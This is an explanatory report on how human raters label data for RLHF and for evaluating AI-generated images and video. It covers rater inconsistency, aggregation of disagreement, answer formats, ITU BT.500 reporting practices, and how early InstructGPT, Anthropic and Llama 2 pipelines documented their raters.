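| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the app prompts, individuals changed their scores a lot, but the changes almost cancelled out in the mean. A larger panel would average out this variation. On the reactor prompts, the new wording lowered the panel's mean by 15 points, and a larger panel would reproduce the drop. The drop is an effect of wording only if the two reactor requests are equivalent, as one researcher judged them to be.

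### The 44 exact repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs with the same prompt, response and model. Scores in the remaining 44 cases differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

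These cases show that a person can give the same text very different scores, so a developer cannot assume that a single score is stable. They do not show how often this happens, because all 44 were chosen because their scores differed, and the analysis leaves out exact repeats with matching scores. The 57% classified as non-attitudes is therefore a share of large inconsistencies, not of all PRISM scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses.

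The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about the content. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a polite greeting, so they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Context effects could also explain some of these cases. PRISM shows people several answers at once, so an ordinary greeting might score 100 beside a broken reply and 50 beside a warmer greeting.

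### Harm verdicts after filtering

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The researchers did not identify these raters with repeated items. They grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for a random group of that rater's scores

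The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that, or 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13.2 as the effect of filtering.

The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took their majority vote on whether its score was above 50 as the verdict. Compared with panels from the full group, panels from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and panels from the less consistent half changed 11. Close verdicts can change whenever a small panel changes, so panels from a randomly chosen half would have been a useful comparison.

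A more basic problem is that themes contain both mild and severe prompts. A rater who scores a worried question about self-injury near 0 and a request for instructions near 100 will have a higher variance within that theme than a rater who gives both a 90. The first rater may be more discerning, but filtering would remove them. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters seem stricter, since someone who treats a whole subject as dangerous gives every prompt about it a high score. The 18.6% therefore shows that verdicts depend on who is on the panel, but not that the removed judgements were errors.

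One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues' wider argument is that a Bradley-Terry model with terms for each rater could already account for these inconsistencies. They reply convincingly that different problems need different remedies, because a developer should discard a non-attitude but rewrite a confusing question. Their second reply, that standard noise models cannot easily handle a lean towards permissive verdicts, is weaker because a rater bias term can represent a consistent lean.

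Another objection is that the raters were not paying attention. The researchers answer that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and vary with the content and wording. But someone who passes a check can still lose concentration later, and the four artifacts look like such lapses. The researchers also reject the view that errors average out in large datasets, because systematic errors do not. The reactor prompts support this argument, but the researchers concede that the effect on trained models is unknown, including whether filtering would improve a reward model.

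Ghafouri and colleagues also expect some developers to object to the cost of repeating items. In their example, five raters each label 2,000 items at 50 cents per label, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each rater then has 100 repeats, which is enough to spot someone who often guesses. Finally, they accept that human preferences may matter less as developers train more on checkable answers and AI-generated labels, but point out that people still decide what counts as safe or helpful.

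### Averaging real disagreements

Even when a developer has reason to believe that people really differ, the simplest option is to average their labels. An assistant has to give some answer, and treating disagreement as noise requires no extra information about the raters. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes this approach. It estimates each rater's reliability, infers one hidden true label per pair, and uses these estimates to identify robust preferences for training. The paper reports better alignment than with standard methods, but notes that most RLHF tasks are open-ended and have no objectively correct answer.

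An average can be highly reproducible without reflecting a shared opinion. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated overall preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, large random panels will show roughly the same split, however strongly the two groups disagree.

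A reward model cannot distinguish a weak shared preference from a strong division between raters using the split in labels alone. If 60% of labels favour answer A, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 60% of people want A and 40% firmly reject it. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards A in both cases, although in the first most users get an answer they like slightly better, while in the second 40% get one they do not want.

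### Modelling groups and individuals

Another option is to predict what different people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes two such methods. Jury learning, from 2022, models every rater in a dataset and lets the developer choose which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions. A 2024 method instead gives priority in training to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst. Both methods still require someone to decide who has influence, either by choosing the jury or by defining the groups.

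These methods need data that record who gave each label. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, covers about 1,500 people from 75 countries and links their scores to surveys of their backgrounds and views. Most participants wrote their own prompts, so PRISM is useful for studying individuals, but two people rarely judged the same answer. Community Alignment, which Meta researchers released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. Some of its prompts went to many raters, so it is easier to see how opinion divides on a question.

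Repeats are just as important here, because a personal model can otherwise learn one person's noise. They also let us estimate the maximum accuracy such a model could reach. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices, which implies that each label matches a steady preference about 85% of the time. Even a perfect model of those preferences would therefore predict only about 85% of the labels. The paper's reward model reached 72.8% on strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge, so it was closer to the maximum than its score suggests. The 85% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from 46 comparisons.

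Video researchers are also moving toward modeling individual viewers. According to Gutiérrez and Brunnström, Lohic Fotio Tiotsop presented a model at VQEG's December 2025 meeting that predicts how an individual viewer will judge a compressed image, whereas older metrics predict only the MOS. A streaming service could use such predictions to send less data to viewers who do not notice mild compression. Personalizing a chatbot's political or medical answers is harder to justify, because the answer a user prefers may be false or harm other people.

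### Deciding whose judgement counts

Coyne argues that developers should first decide why they are asking raters at all. Raters can extend the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They can also provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, which means that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree. The choice affects the whole labelling process:

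| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | Does agreement between raters show quality? | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Usually a single verdict |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Usually a single verdict |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | No | Share of votes |
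| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | No | Whatever rule is fair and legitimate |

Disagreement is mostly error in the first two rows. In the third it is part of what the developer wants to measure, and in the fourth it resembles a divided vote. Repeated items are useful in all four because they identify raters who choose differently each time, and those raters' answers add little information even when the goal is to record preferences.

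Coyne would use factual evidence to check a medication dose, and evidence about a community's views to decide whether quoting a song lyric is offensive. Designers can settle matters of style, such as whether the assistant sounds excited or neutral, because the assistant is their product. Coyne recommends using authority to settle politically controversial questions, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne argues that refusing to state the facts raises a question of democratic legitimacy even when they are clear.

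That example is debatable, because a chatbot that declines to state a well-established result may mislead its users, and a representative vote would not change that. Many prompts also combine several kinds of question. An answer about vaccines can contain a factual error, an offensive phrase and an irritating tone, and a rater who reports only which answer is better does not reveal which of these determined the choice. Coyne therefore recommends separate questions and labelling processes for different qualities. Vague instructions leave each rater to guess whether to apply company policy, public opinion or personal judgement, which may partly explain why raters often disagree.

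Authority is the hardest role to create because raters work for the developer and may not be able to overrule it. Coyne argues that organizations can set up bodies that operate at arm's length, as governments do with independent agencies. The raters would have to be a random or representative group, and the developer would have to agree to follow their decisions. An ordinary pool of contractors meets neither condition. If a developer removes raters who disagree with its staff and then presents the remaining labels as the public's view, it shifts responsibility onto people who had no real say.

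The results of separate processes must still be combined in one assistant, so somebody must decide how much an offensive phrase counts against a correct answer. Coyne leaves this unresolved, but points out that any single reward score already contains such a weighting. Before averaging any labels, the developer must decide whether the designers, experts or a representative panel will set the weighting.

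## How are AI-generated images and videos rated today?

Two groups of researchers ask people to judge AI-generated images and videos. Researchers with a background in video quality testing seat a small panel in a laboratory and publish mean opinion scores. Researchers who train image generators mostly ask people to choose between two images, and sometimes recruit thousands of them. Both groups use the same kind of material, which makes it easy to compare the strengths and weaknesses of their methods.

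### Panels and crowds

In an early panel study, *AGIQA-3K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), twenty-one graduate students scored 2,982 images from six generators. Each half-hour session covered 213 images, which left about eight seconds per image. The students used one slider to rate how good the image looked and another to rate how well it matched the prompt. To allow for changes in strictness between sessions, the researchers shifted the scores so that every session had the same average. This is reasonable if each session has a similar mix of images.

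Panels still work in much the same way. *TREND-10K* (2026) cites BT.500 and reports at least 15 raters for each video. *CamWorldQA* (2026) reports screening for outliers with the BT.500 kurtosis method and excluding one rater.

The largest recent example is HVEval+, a collection of 20,000 videos of people, made by 24 generators (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos*). In a laboratory, 33 raters scored the videos on three qualities: how good the individual frames looked, how smooth and consistent the motion was, and how well the video matched the prompt. They also compared 60,000 pairs, each on one of these qualities, because the researchers considered scores alone too noisy. Giving every video 15 ratings would mean about 9,100 videos per rater. At 23 seconds per clip, the time a standard single-stimulus test allows, this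 would take each rater 58 hours.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) avoided that cost in *Pick-a-Pic* by building a free image generator and recording which images its users preferred. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or called a tie. The website then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. In total, 6,394 users made 968,965 choices on 66,798 prompts. The users knew what they had wanted from the prompt, which a hired rater has to guess. However, the winning image stayed for the next round, so successive choices are not independent.

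| | AGIQA-3K | HVEval+ | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 21 students in a laboratory | 33 people in a laboratory | 6,394 users of a website |
| Labels per item | 21 scores per image on each of two questions | Average score per video; majority choice per pair | One choice per pair |
| Screening | Correlation between raters | 15-item entry test, check after each batch, BT.500 outlier rules | Login, limit on choices per user, bans for implausibly fast choices |
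| Agreement or error given with the method | None | None | Other people matched the user's choice 68.0% of the time |

Neither panel study reports a confidence interval where it describes its method, although one is easy to calculate from a panel's ratings. If the students' ratings in AGIQA-3K varied about as much as those of a typical video panel, with a standard deviation of 0.8, each image's score is uncertain by about ±0.34.

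Friends and colleagues of the researchers scored 68.0% on Pick-a-Pic when they tried to predict users' choices. Random guessing scored 56.8%, because a prediction earns half a point when either it or the user's choice is a tie, but not both. Some of the mismatch between predictions and choices must reflect taste or missing context rather than error. PickScore, a reward model trained on the users' choices, scored 70.5%, which Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman. But the test had only 500 examples, so each score is uncertain by up to four points, and PickScore's lead could be due to chance.

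Reward models predict the choices in HVEval+ much better. The one Wu and colleagues trained matched the panel's choice on 96.6% of pairs for frame quality and 90.5% for match to the prompt. Those figures would have been lower if the labels had contained a lot of random error. Majority votes and narrower questions help, but the pairs were also easier, because the researchers drew them at random from generators ranging from small 2023 models, with pictures 256 pixels wide, to Sora and Kling. Clean labels on such pairs are weak evidence of how well the same panel could separate two current models of similar quality.

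Preference data also stays in use for years. *FestDPO* (2026) describes training an image generator on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, with 851,293 pairs, more than three years after the first version appeared. Pick-a-Pic's images come from models such as Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the choices partly reflect faults that newer generators no longer have. Another widely used collection, HPSv2, has about 798,000 choices on 434,000 pairs, an average of fewer than two per pair. A successor, HPSv3, followed in 2025.

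### Looks, prompt and physics

A generated clip has no original, so raters can compare it only with its prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a coin tightening a screw. The model may produce a sharp, attractive video in which somebody uses a screwdriver, or one in which the coin passes through the screw. A rater who can give only one score has to decide how much each fault matters, and nobody else can tell from the score what the rater decided.

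One of these faults can worsen more than another. In AGIQA-3K, Midjourney's images looked good regardless of prompt length, but they matched long prompts less well because the model left out more of the details. *TailOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer image and video models on ordinary tool use, on unusual but workable substitutes such as the coin, and on tools that could not do the job. The models did worse as the tasks became stranger. Their scores fell most for whether the interaction was correct and physically realistic, and less for how good the picture looked, so a score for looks alone would have missed most of the decline.

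An overall score reflects all of these faults, but how much each one affects it depends on the material. In *Physics Question Scene Graph*, Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues (2026) had eight people score 195 videos from 1 to 5 for objects, actions, physics and overall match to the prompt. The overall score correlated at 0.85 with the physics score, 0.66 with actions and 0.44 with objects.

People may care more about whether the right objects appear than these results suggest. The prompts came from a physics benchmark, which may have drawn raters' attention to physics. The objects were also rarely wrong. In an automatic check of the same three generators, 86% to 98% of the questions about objects got a "yes", compared with 46% to 69% of those about physics. A quality that hardly varies cannot explain much of the variation in an overall score. With a weaker generator that often left objects out,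 the same raters might have produced the opposite order.

When a model is trained on overall choices, their mixture of looks and accuracy becomes part of the reward. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than CLIP-H, a general model for matching images with text, and that these images sometimes followed the prompt less closely. This is hard to correct with only overall choices, but separate labels for looks and accuracy let a developer change the weight of each without having the images labeled again.

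Researchers have divided ratings of AI-generated images and videos into separate scores in several ways. In *AIGCIQA2023* (2023), 28 students scored images separately for quality, authenticity and match to the prompt. TREND-10K also has separate scores for aesthetics and for how strongly a video looks AI-generated. Looking authentic is different from obeying physics, since a cartoon can have believable motion and a lifelike video can show a glass falling upwards.

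A rater who dislikes a video's style may also mark down its physics, even when separate questions cover the two. HVEval+ reduces this risk in its pair comparisons by asking about only one quality per pair. Some questions also depend on others. If the prompt mentions a falling ball and the video has no ball, a rater cannot judge whether the fall looks natural. Pothiraj and colleagues therefore arrange yes/no questions in order, from objects to actions to physics, and count the later ones as failed if an earlier one fails. When people answered the questions, this rule raised the correlation with overall scores from 0.75 to 0.80. Their answers covered only 30 videos, so the gain may be due to chance, but the rule also saves raters from answering meaningless questions.

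### Scores, yes/no questions and marked regions

Once the questions are separate, each can have its own answer format. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this in May 2026. The same six raters, all with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, used every format. For each kind of judgement, the researchers took 30 prompts and generated an image from each with three models, giving 90 images. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect):

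| What raters judged | Format | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual faults | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.27–0.50 |
| Visual faults | Painting over the faulty regions | 0.82 | 0.56–0.89 |
| Text within the image | Yes/no | 0.63 | 0.47–0.75 |
| Text within the image | Graded score | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Text within the image | Word by word | 0.89 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Landmarks, art styles and named things | Yes/no | 0.47 | 0.25–0.68 |
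| Landmarks, art styles and named things | Yes/no with example images | 0.57 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Landmarks, art styles and named things | Graded score with example images | 0.64 | 0.54–0.72 |

Text shows most clearly why the format matters. If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" and one letter is wrong, a yes/no question forces raters to choose between passing a misspelled sign and failing a nearly correct one. In the word-by-word format, they mark each expected word as right or wrong and also mark any gap that contains extra text. The score is

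max(0, correct words − gaps with extra text) / expected words

A sign with two of its three words correct and one stray word scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Raters still have to read the sign, but they no longer have to decide how serious a small mistake is.

For landmarks and styles, raters' main problem was not knowing the answer. They chose "unsure" 63% of the time when they saw only the generated image, and 2.5% of the time when they also saw up to three real photographs or paintings as examples. These examples partly serve the purpose of a reference in a video test. The intervals for alpha overlap, so the gain in agreement is less certain than the fall in "unsure" answers.

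The result for visual faults needs more caution. Eldesokey and colleagues scored each painted region by the share of the image it covered, then counted how often the highest and lowest raters were at least 40% of the scale apart. This happened for 62.2% of images when raters gave scores from 1 to 5, and for none when they painted. But one rater would have to paint at least 40% of an image to produce such a gap, and in the researchers' later test of four models, the painted regions covered an average of only 0.2% to 0.5% of the image. The absence of large gaps is therefore very weak evidence that painting makes raters agree more.

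Alpha is a fairer comparison because it accounts for the spread of the scores, and it still favours painting. However, area is a poor measure of how bad a fault is. A sixth finger covers few pixels but can ruin a portrait, while a slightly smeared lawn covers many and may not bother anyone. The four models scored within 0.003 of one another on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that recent generators have nearly closed the gap in visual faults, but the measure may be insensitive. The painted regions still show developers where the faults are, and a severity score could be collected alongside them.

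Eldesokey and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller groups from six raters. They report that agreement stabilized with four or five raters in the better formats, while scores for visual faults were still unstable with six. Any two groups of five drawn from the same six people share at least four members, so their results are bound to be similar. The comparison between formats is still fair because all of them went through the same procedure, but this procedure does not show how many raters an accurate score needs.

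The alphas give a rough answer to that. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one person's rating, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Reaching a reliability of 0.9 for the average rating takes 15 raters when alpha is 0.39, six when it is 0.63, and two when it is 0.82 or 0.89. A better format can therefore save more labels than any screening rule, provided it still measures what the developer cares about. The researchers did not test pair comparison because it does not show what is wrong with an image. The study also does not show whether ordinary online raters would agree with each other as well as the six specialists did.

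### Entry tests and spot checks

Some projects train and test their raters to get consistent scores. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the image and video company KlingAI, tests whether generated images get facts right, such as how a convex lens bends light. Its raters went through training, a pilot round and discussion of disagreements, then had to pass a qualification test against reference answers. Three qualified raters scored each image from 1 to 5 for image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction, without seeing one another's scores.

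All three raters gave the same score in 57.0% of cases, and their highest and lowest scores were one point apart in 30.2%. In the remaining 12.8%, the gap was two or more points, and the item went to review. Alpha before review was 0.72. These shares imply a standard deviation between raters of at least 0.48, so the average of three ratings for a single image is uncertain by at least ±0.54. That is too imprecise to rank individual images, but the benchmark averages 100 images per model.

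The instructions also said that a factual mistake alone could not lower the score for image quality, though it could lower overall satisfaction. One Midjourney image received a 4 for aesthetics, a 1 for factual correctness and a 2 overall. However, an AI model judged the facts, and the raters could see its evidence while they worked. If the model misled all three raters in the same way, they would agree more. Hiding the evidence for a random subset of the images would show how much it influences the raters.

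Yu and colleagues also had five people answer 288 yes/no questions about facts in the images. All five gave the same answer to 82.6% of the questions. On average, two of them agreed about 92% of the time, which implies that each answer was right about 96% of the time if their errors were independent. Narrow factual questions like these can make good gold questions for a labelling project.

*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained 15 raters with feedback on pilot rounds of 30 to 50 videos, much as RoboJudge did. The raters scored visual quality, match to the prompt and physical consistency from 1 to 5, with a short comment on each. Reviewers spot-checked 10% to 20% of the work, and raters had to revise inconsistent work. In two trials of 30 videos each, all raters were within one point of each other on 80% to 97% of videos, depending on the trial and the question. Alpha ranged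 from 0.78 to 0.92.

These alphas are higher than the one in KnowVis, but they don't necessarily mean the raters were better. The videos came from more than 20 generators, early and recent, and people agree more easily when quality varies widely. The figures are also imprecise because each trial had only 30 videos. An observed 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 91%.

Some scores in the finished dataset are averages of a human rating and an AI rating. He and colleagues gave an AI model sampled video frames and the raters' comments, but not their scores, and asked it to score each video. If the model's score was within one point of the rater's, they kept the rater's. If the two were two points apart, they used the average. For larger gaps, they ran the model again, up to three times. They ultimately discarded fewer than 10% of entries. In a sample of 14,853 scores, 13.9% differed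 by two points and 2.6% by more.

This catches slips, such as a score of 5 beside a comment about severe blur. It also moves about one score in seven towards the AI model's assessment and can remove videos on which a person and the model firmly disagree. In some of those videos, the person may have noticed something that the model could not detect. Sending the disputed videos to a second rater would have kept that information and added little work, since they account for 2.6% of scores.

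### Work on a standard

Researchers who rate generated video still borrow from BT.500, which does not cover how to ask whether a clip follows its prompt. VQEG has set up a working group on this problem. According to VQEG's *Subjective and objective assessment of GenAI content (SOGAI)*, the group wants to standardize human tests and automatic metrics for generated video, audio and images, including new videos made from prompts, automatic dubbing and changes of visual style. It proposes replacing "rate the quality of this video" with more specific questions, such as questions about translation and lip sync for a dubbed film, or about consistency with the prompt and general plausibility for a video made from a prompt. The group expects difficulty because users want different things and disagree about what following a prompt means.

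There appears to be no published standard specifically for how people should rate AI-generated video, but ITU has two documents on related subjects. In September 2026, China submitted a *Study on Subjective Quality Assessment Methods for AI-Generated Video* to Working Party 6C, the ITU-R group that deals with programme production and quality assessment. China filed it as an information document, not a draft standard, and only its title and date are public. The other document, *Technical requirements and assessment methods of generative artificial intelligence enabled multimedia applications* (F.748.57), has been in force since October 2025 and covers much more than the rating of video.

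Researchers use the same words for different things when they rate AI-generated images and videos. HVEval+ includes both aesthetics and distorted bodies in frame quality, while KnowVis separates aesthetics from image quality. VideoScore2 lists distortions under both visual quality and physical consistency. A hand with six fingers could therefore lower a different score in each dataset, and a developer who pools the datasets' "quality" labels would train a reward model on several definitions of quality.

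## Which of these practices do RLHF pipelines follow?

BT.500 sets out what a laboratory has to publish along with its scores. ITU requires a mean and a 95% confidence interval for everything tested, plus a list of details that other laboratories need to interpret the results. ITU wrote the list for television, but each item has a rough equivalent in preference labelling:

| BT.500 reporting item | Equivalent for preference labels |
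|---|---|
| Test configuration | Instructions, question and labelling tool |
| Test materials | Source, topics and languages of the prompts |
| Image source and display | Models that wrote the outputs, and how raters saw them |
| Number and type of raters | The same |
| Reference systems | Baseline model or expert answers |
| Grand mean score | Share of pairs at each preference strength |
| Mean scores and intervals before and after excluding raters | Agreement or win rates before and after exclusions |

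The grand mean is the average of all scores in the experiment. For preference labels, the share of pairs at each preference strength would show whether raters mostly saw obvious winners or near-ties. The ITU also asks for details such as the panel's age range, gender and occupation, because a panel's skill can affect its scores.

### Choosing and preparing raters

Three early pipelines are documented well enough to compare with the standard: OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" assistant and Meta's Llama 2. Their papers date from 2022 and 2023, so they don't show what these companies do now.

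For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues recruited raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and gave candidates a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs, wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but these were soft limits and they made the final choice by judgement. New raters then received onboarding and detailed instructions, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. In one way this is more thorough than BT.500, whose entry tests check raters' eyesight but not their judgement.

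*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a lighter process at Anthropic. The researchers opened the task to US workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. They then reviewed the most prolific raters, about 20 people who had produced roughly 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who write well also judge well, and found writing easier to check than labels. The raters mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers with links that didn't work.

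Meta tested raters on grammar, reading comprehension, writing, sensitive topics and grading answers. *Decoding Alignment*, a 2025 audit of what model developers disclose, notes that Meta describes these tests in connection with written example answers. The tests may not have applied to the raters who supplied preference labels. The audit also found no information on the number or demographics of Llama 2 raters, and nothing on these points in Meta's later reports.

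OpenAI gave more of the personal details that ITU asks for. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35. There were about 40 raters in total, so the full group may have had a different makeup.

### What raters judged, and how many judged it

InstructGPT's raters ranked several outputs at a time, and the labelling tool encouraged them to tie outputs of similar quality. Anthropic's raters chatted with the model, choosing between two replies at each turn and continuing from the one they chose. Llama 2's raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and graded the strength of their preference.

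A video laboratory would want at least 15 people to judge each item. Ouyang and colleagues had only one rater label most comparisons, because of the cost. Anthropic's method also produces one label per pair, since only the person in the conversation makes the choice. *Llama 2* does not report how many labels each pair received, but Meta chose simple comparisons mainly to cover as many different prompts as possible, which is a sensible priority for training data.

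More recent datasets show that several labels per pair are feasible. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, required three to five independent raters for each pair, who graded the winner as slightly better, better or much better. Under its published guidelines, raters of multilingual answers penalize a reply in the wrong language, and raters of code check its comments and style. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, collected four labels per pair from native English speakers with a university degree. It also randomized the order of the two answers to prevent order bias, a step the three early papers do not mention for their training labels.

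Both Anthropic and Meta collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that separating the two made labels more consistent. Raters agreed with one another on 61.65% of pairs when they gave a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged each separately. They also agreed more with the researchers. This required no extra raters, although each pair needed more answers.

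The early papers describe their test materials fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues report the type, length and language of their prompts. Text generation made up 45.6% of the prompts and open questions 12.4%, and about 96% of the dataset was in English. They also limited each customer to 200 prompts and kept the customers in the test set separate from those in the training set. These details help a reader judge what the results apply to, which is why the ITU asks for a description of the test material.

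### How much raters agreed

OpenAI had already run into low agreement in an earlier project. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Raters then chose the best of four outputs. Their choices matched the researchers' 38% of the time on a task about the sentiment of text and 46% of the time on summaries, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers wrote that this low agreement made it harder for Scale AI to check quality.

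InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. If all their disagreement were random error, each label would be right about 84% of the time. A second group, who supplied no training labels and did not take the selection test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 ± 1.3%. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a selection test worked. The test may still have been useful, because it aimed partly to find people who notice harmful content, and the two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty.

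The 2019 paper warns that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the raters who trained it, because the model may have learned their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues used the second group to check for this, and found that these new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. They also divided the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% of the choices made by the groups used in training. This resembles repeating a video test in a second laboratory, and the small drop suggests that the reward models had mostly learned preferences that the groups shared.

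Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters on only about 63% of pairs, a level of agreement they called poor. They used about 320 pairs, so the 95% interval is roughly ±5 percentage points. They suspected the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Without something like a grand mean, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 63% and InstructGPT's 72.6% came from differences between the raters and how much from differences between the pairs.

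Meta reports that its raters agreed more on clearly different answers, but gives no agreement rate with this statement. The accuracy of its helpfulness reward model on new pairs offers some indirect evidence:

| Rater's grade for the chosen answer | Reward model agreed with the rater |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

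On the closest pairs, the model did little better than chance. Either the raters were nearly guessing or they noticed differences that the model had not learned to recognize. Collecting a second label on a few hundred of these pairs would help show which.

### Checks during the job

Few papers describe how developers check raters after rating begins. Bai and colleagues banned a few people for very low-quality data but chose not to filter raters by agreement. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

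*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating RLHF, compared each rater's choices with GPT-4's. One rater agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, far less than the other raters did. Random clicking would produce about the same rate, so the check was useful. It also doesn't require anyone else to label the same pairs. Less frequent disagreement with GPT-4 would be much weaker evidence of carelessness.

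Meta later added more quality control. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta assessed the collected data, improved the prompts and gave raters systematic feedback. For some pairs, raters also edited the better answer, which gave Meta three ranked answers: edited, chosen and rejected.

The table below compares the three early pipelines' training labels. "Not done" means that the paper either says the practice wasn't followed or describes a method that rules it out. "Not reported" means that the paper doesn't mention the practice, so the developer may have followed it. The last column names another project that documents the practice.

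| Practice | InstructGPT | Anthropic | Llama 2 | Documented elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by a test or work sample | Done | Done | Done | *HREF* |
| Onboarding, training or feedback | Done | Not reported | Not reported | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Several raters for every pair | Not done | Not done | Not reported | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |
| Strength of preference | Not done | Done | Done | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |
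| Random order of the two outputs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | *HREF* |
| Agreement rate | Done | Done | Not reported | *Safe RLHF* |
| Margin of error for agreement | Done | Not reported | Not reported | Eldesokey and colleagues |
| Screening raters by their labels | Not reported | Not done | Not reported | *AlpacaFarm* |
| Same pair shown twice to one rater | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
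| Fixed anchor pairs in every batch | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | None found |

The Llama 2 entry gives credit for a selection test that may not have covered preference raters. The developers did best on preparation, such as choosing raters and writing instructions. The least documented practices are repeated pairs, which distinguish carelessness from differences in taste, and anchor pairs, which reveal drift between batches.

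These papers also show little sign of following the ITU's rule that a video laboratory that excludes raters must publish its results with and without them. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest grade of preference. Meta dropped safety comparisons in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that people would prefer safer answers. Both choices make sense for training, but they also make the remaining labels look more consistent.

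### Reporting across language research

Patchy reporting is common outside these companies too. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main natural language processing conferences and in one journal. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation", and found 1,995 candidates. Of these, 1,603 contained usable descriptions of human labelling, covering 2,667 tasks.

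An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details from each paper. To test it, the researchers had people extract the same details from 41 other papers and settle their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time. The model's answers are accurate enough to show broad patterns but not to judge a particular paper.

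| Detail reported | Tasks in 2018–2021 | Tasks in 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of raters | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Raters per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |
| Whether raters were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Guidelines complete enough to repeat the task | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |

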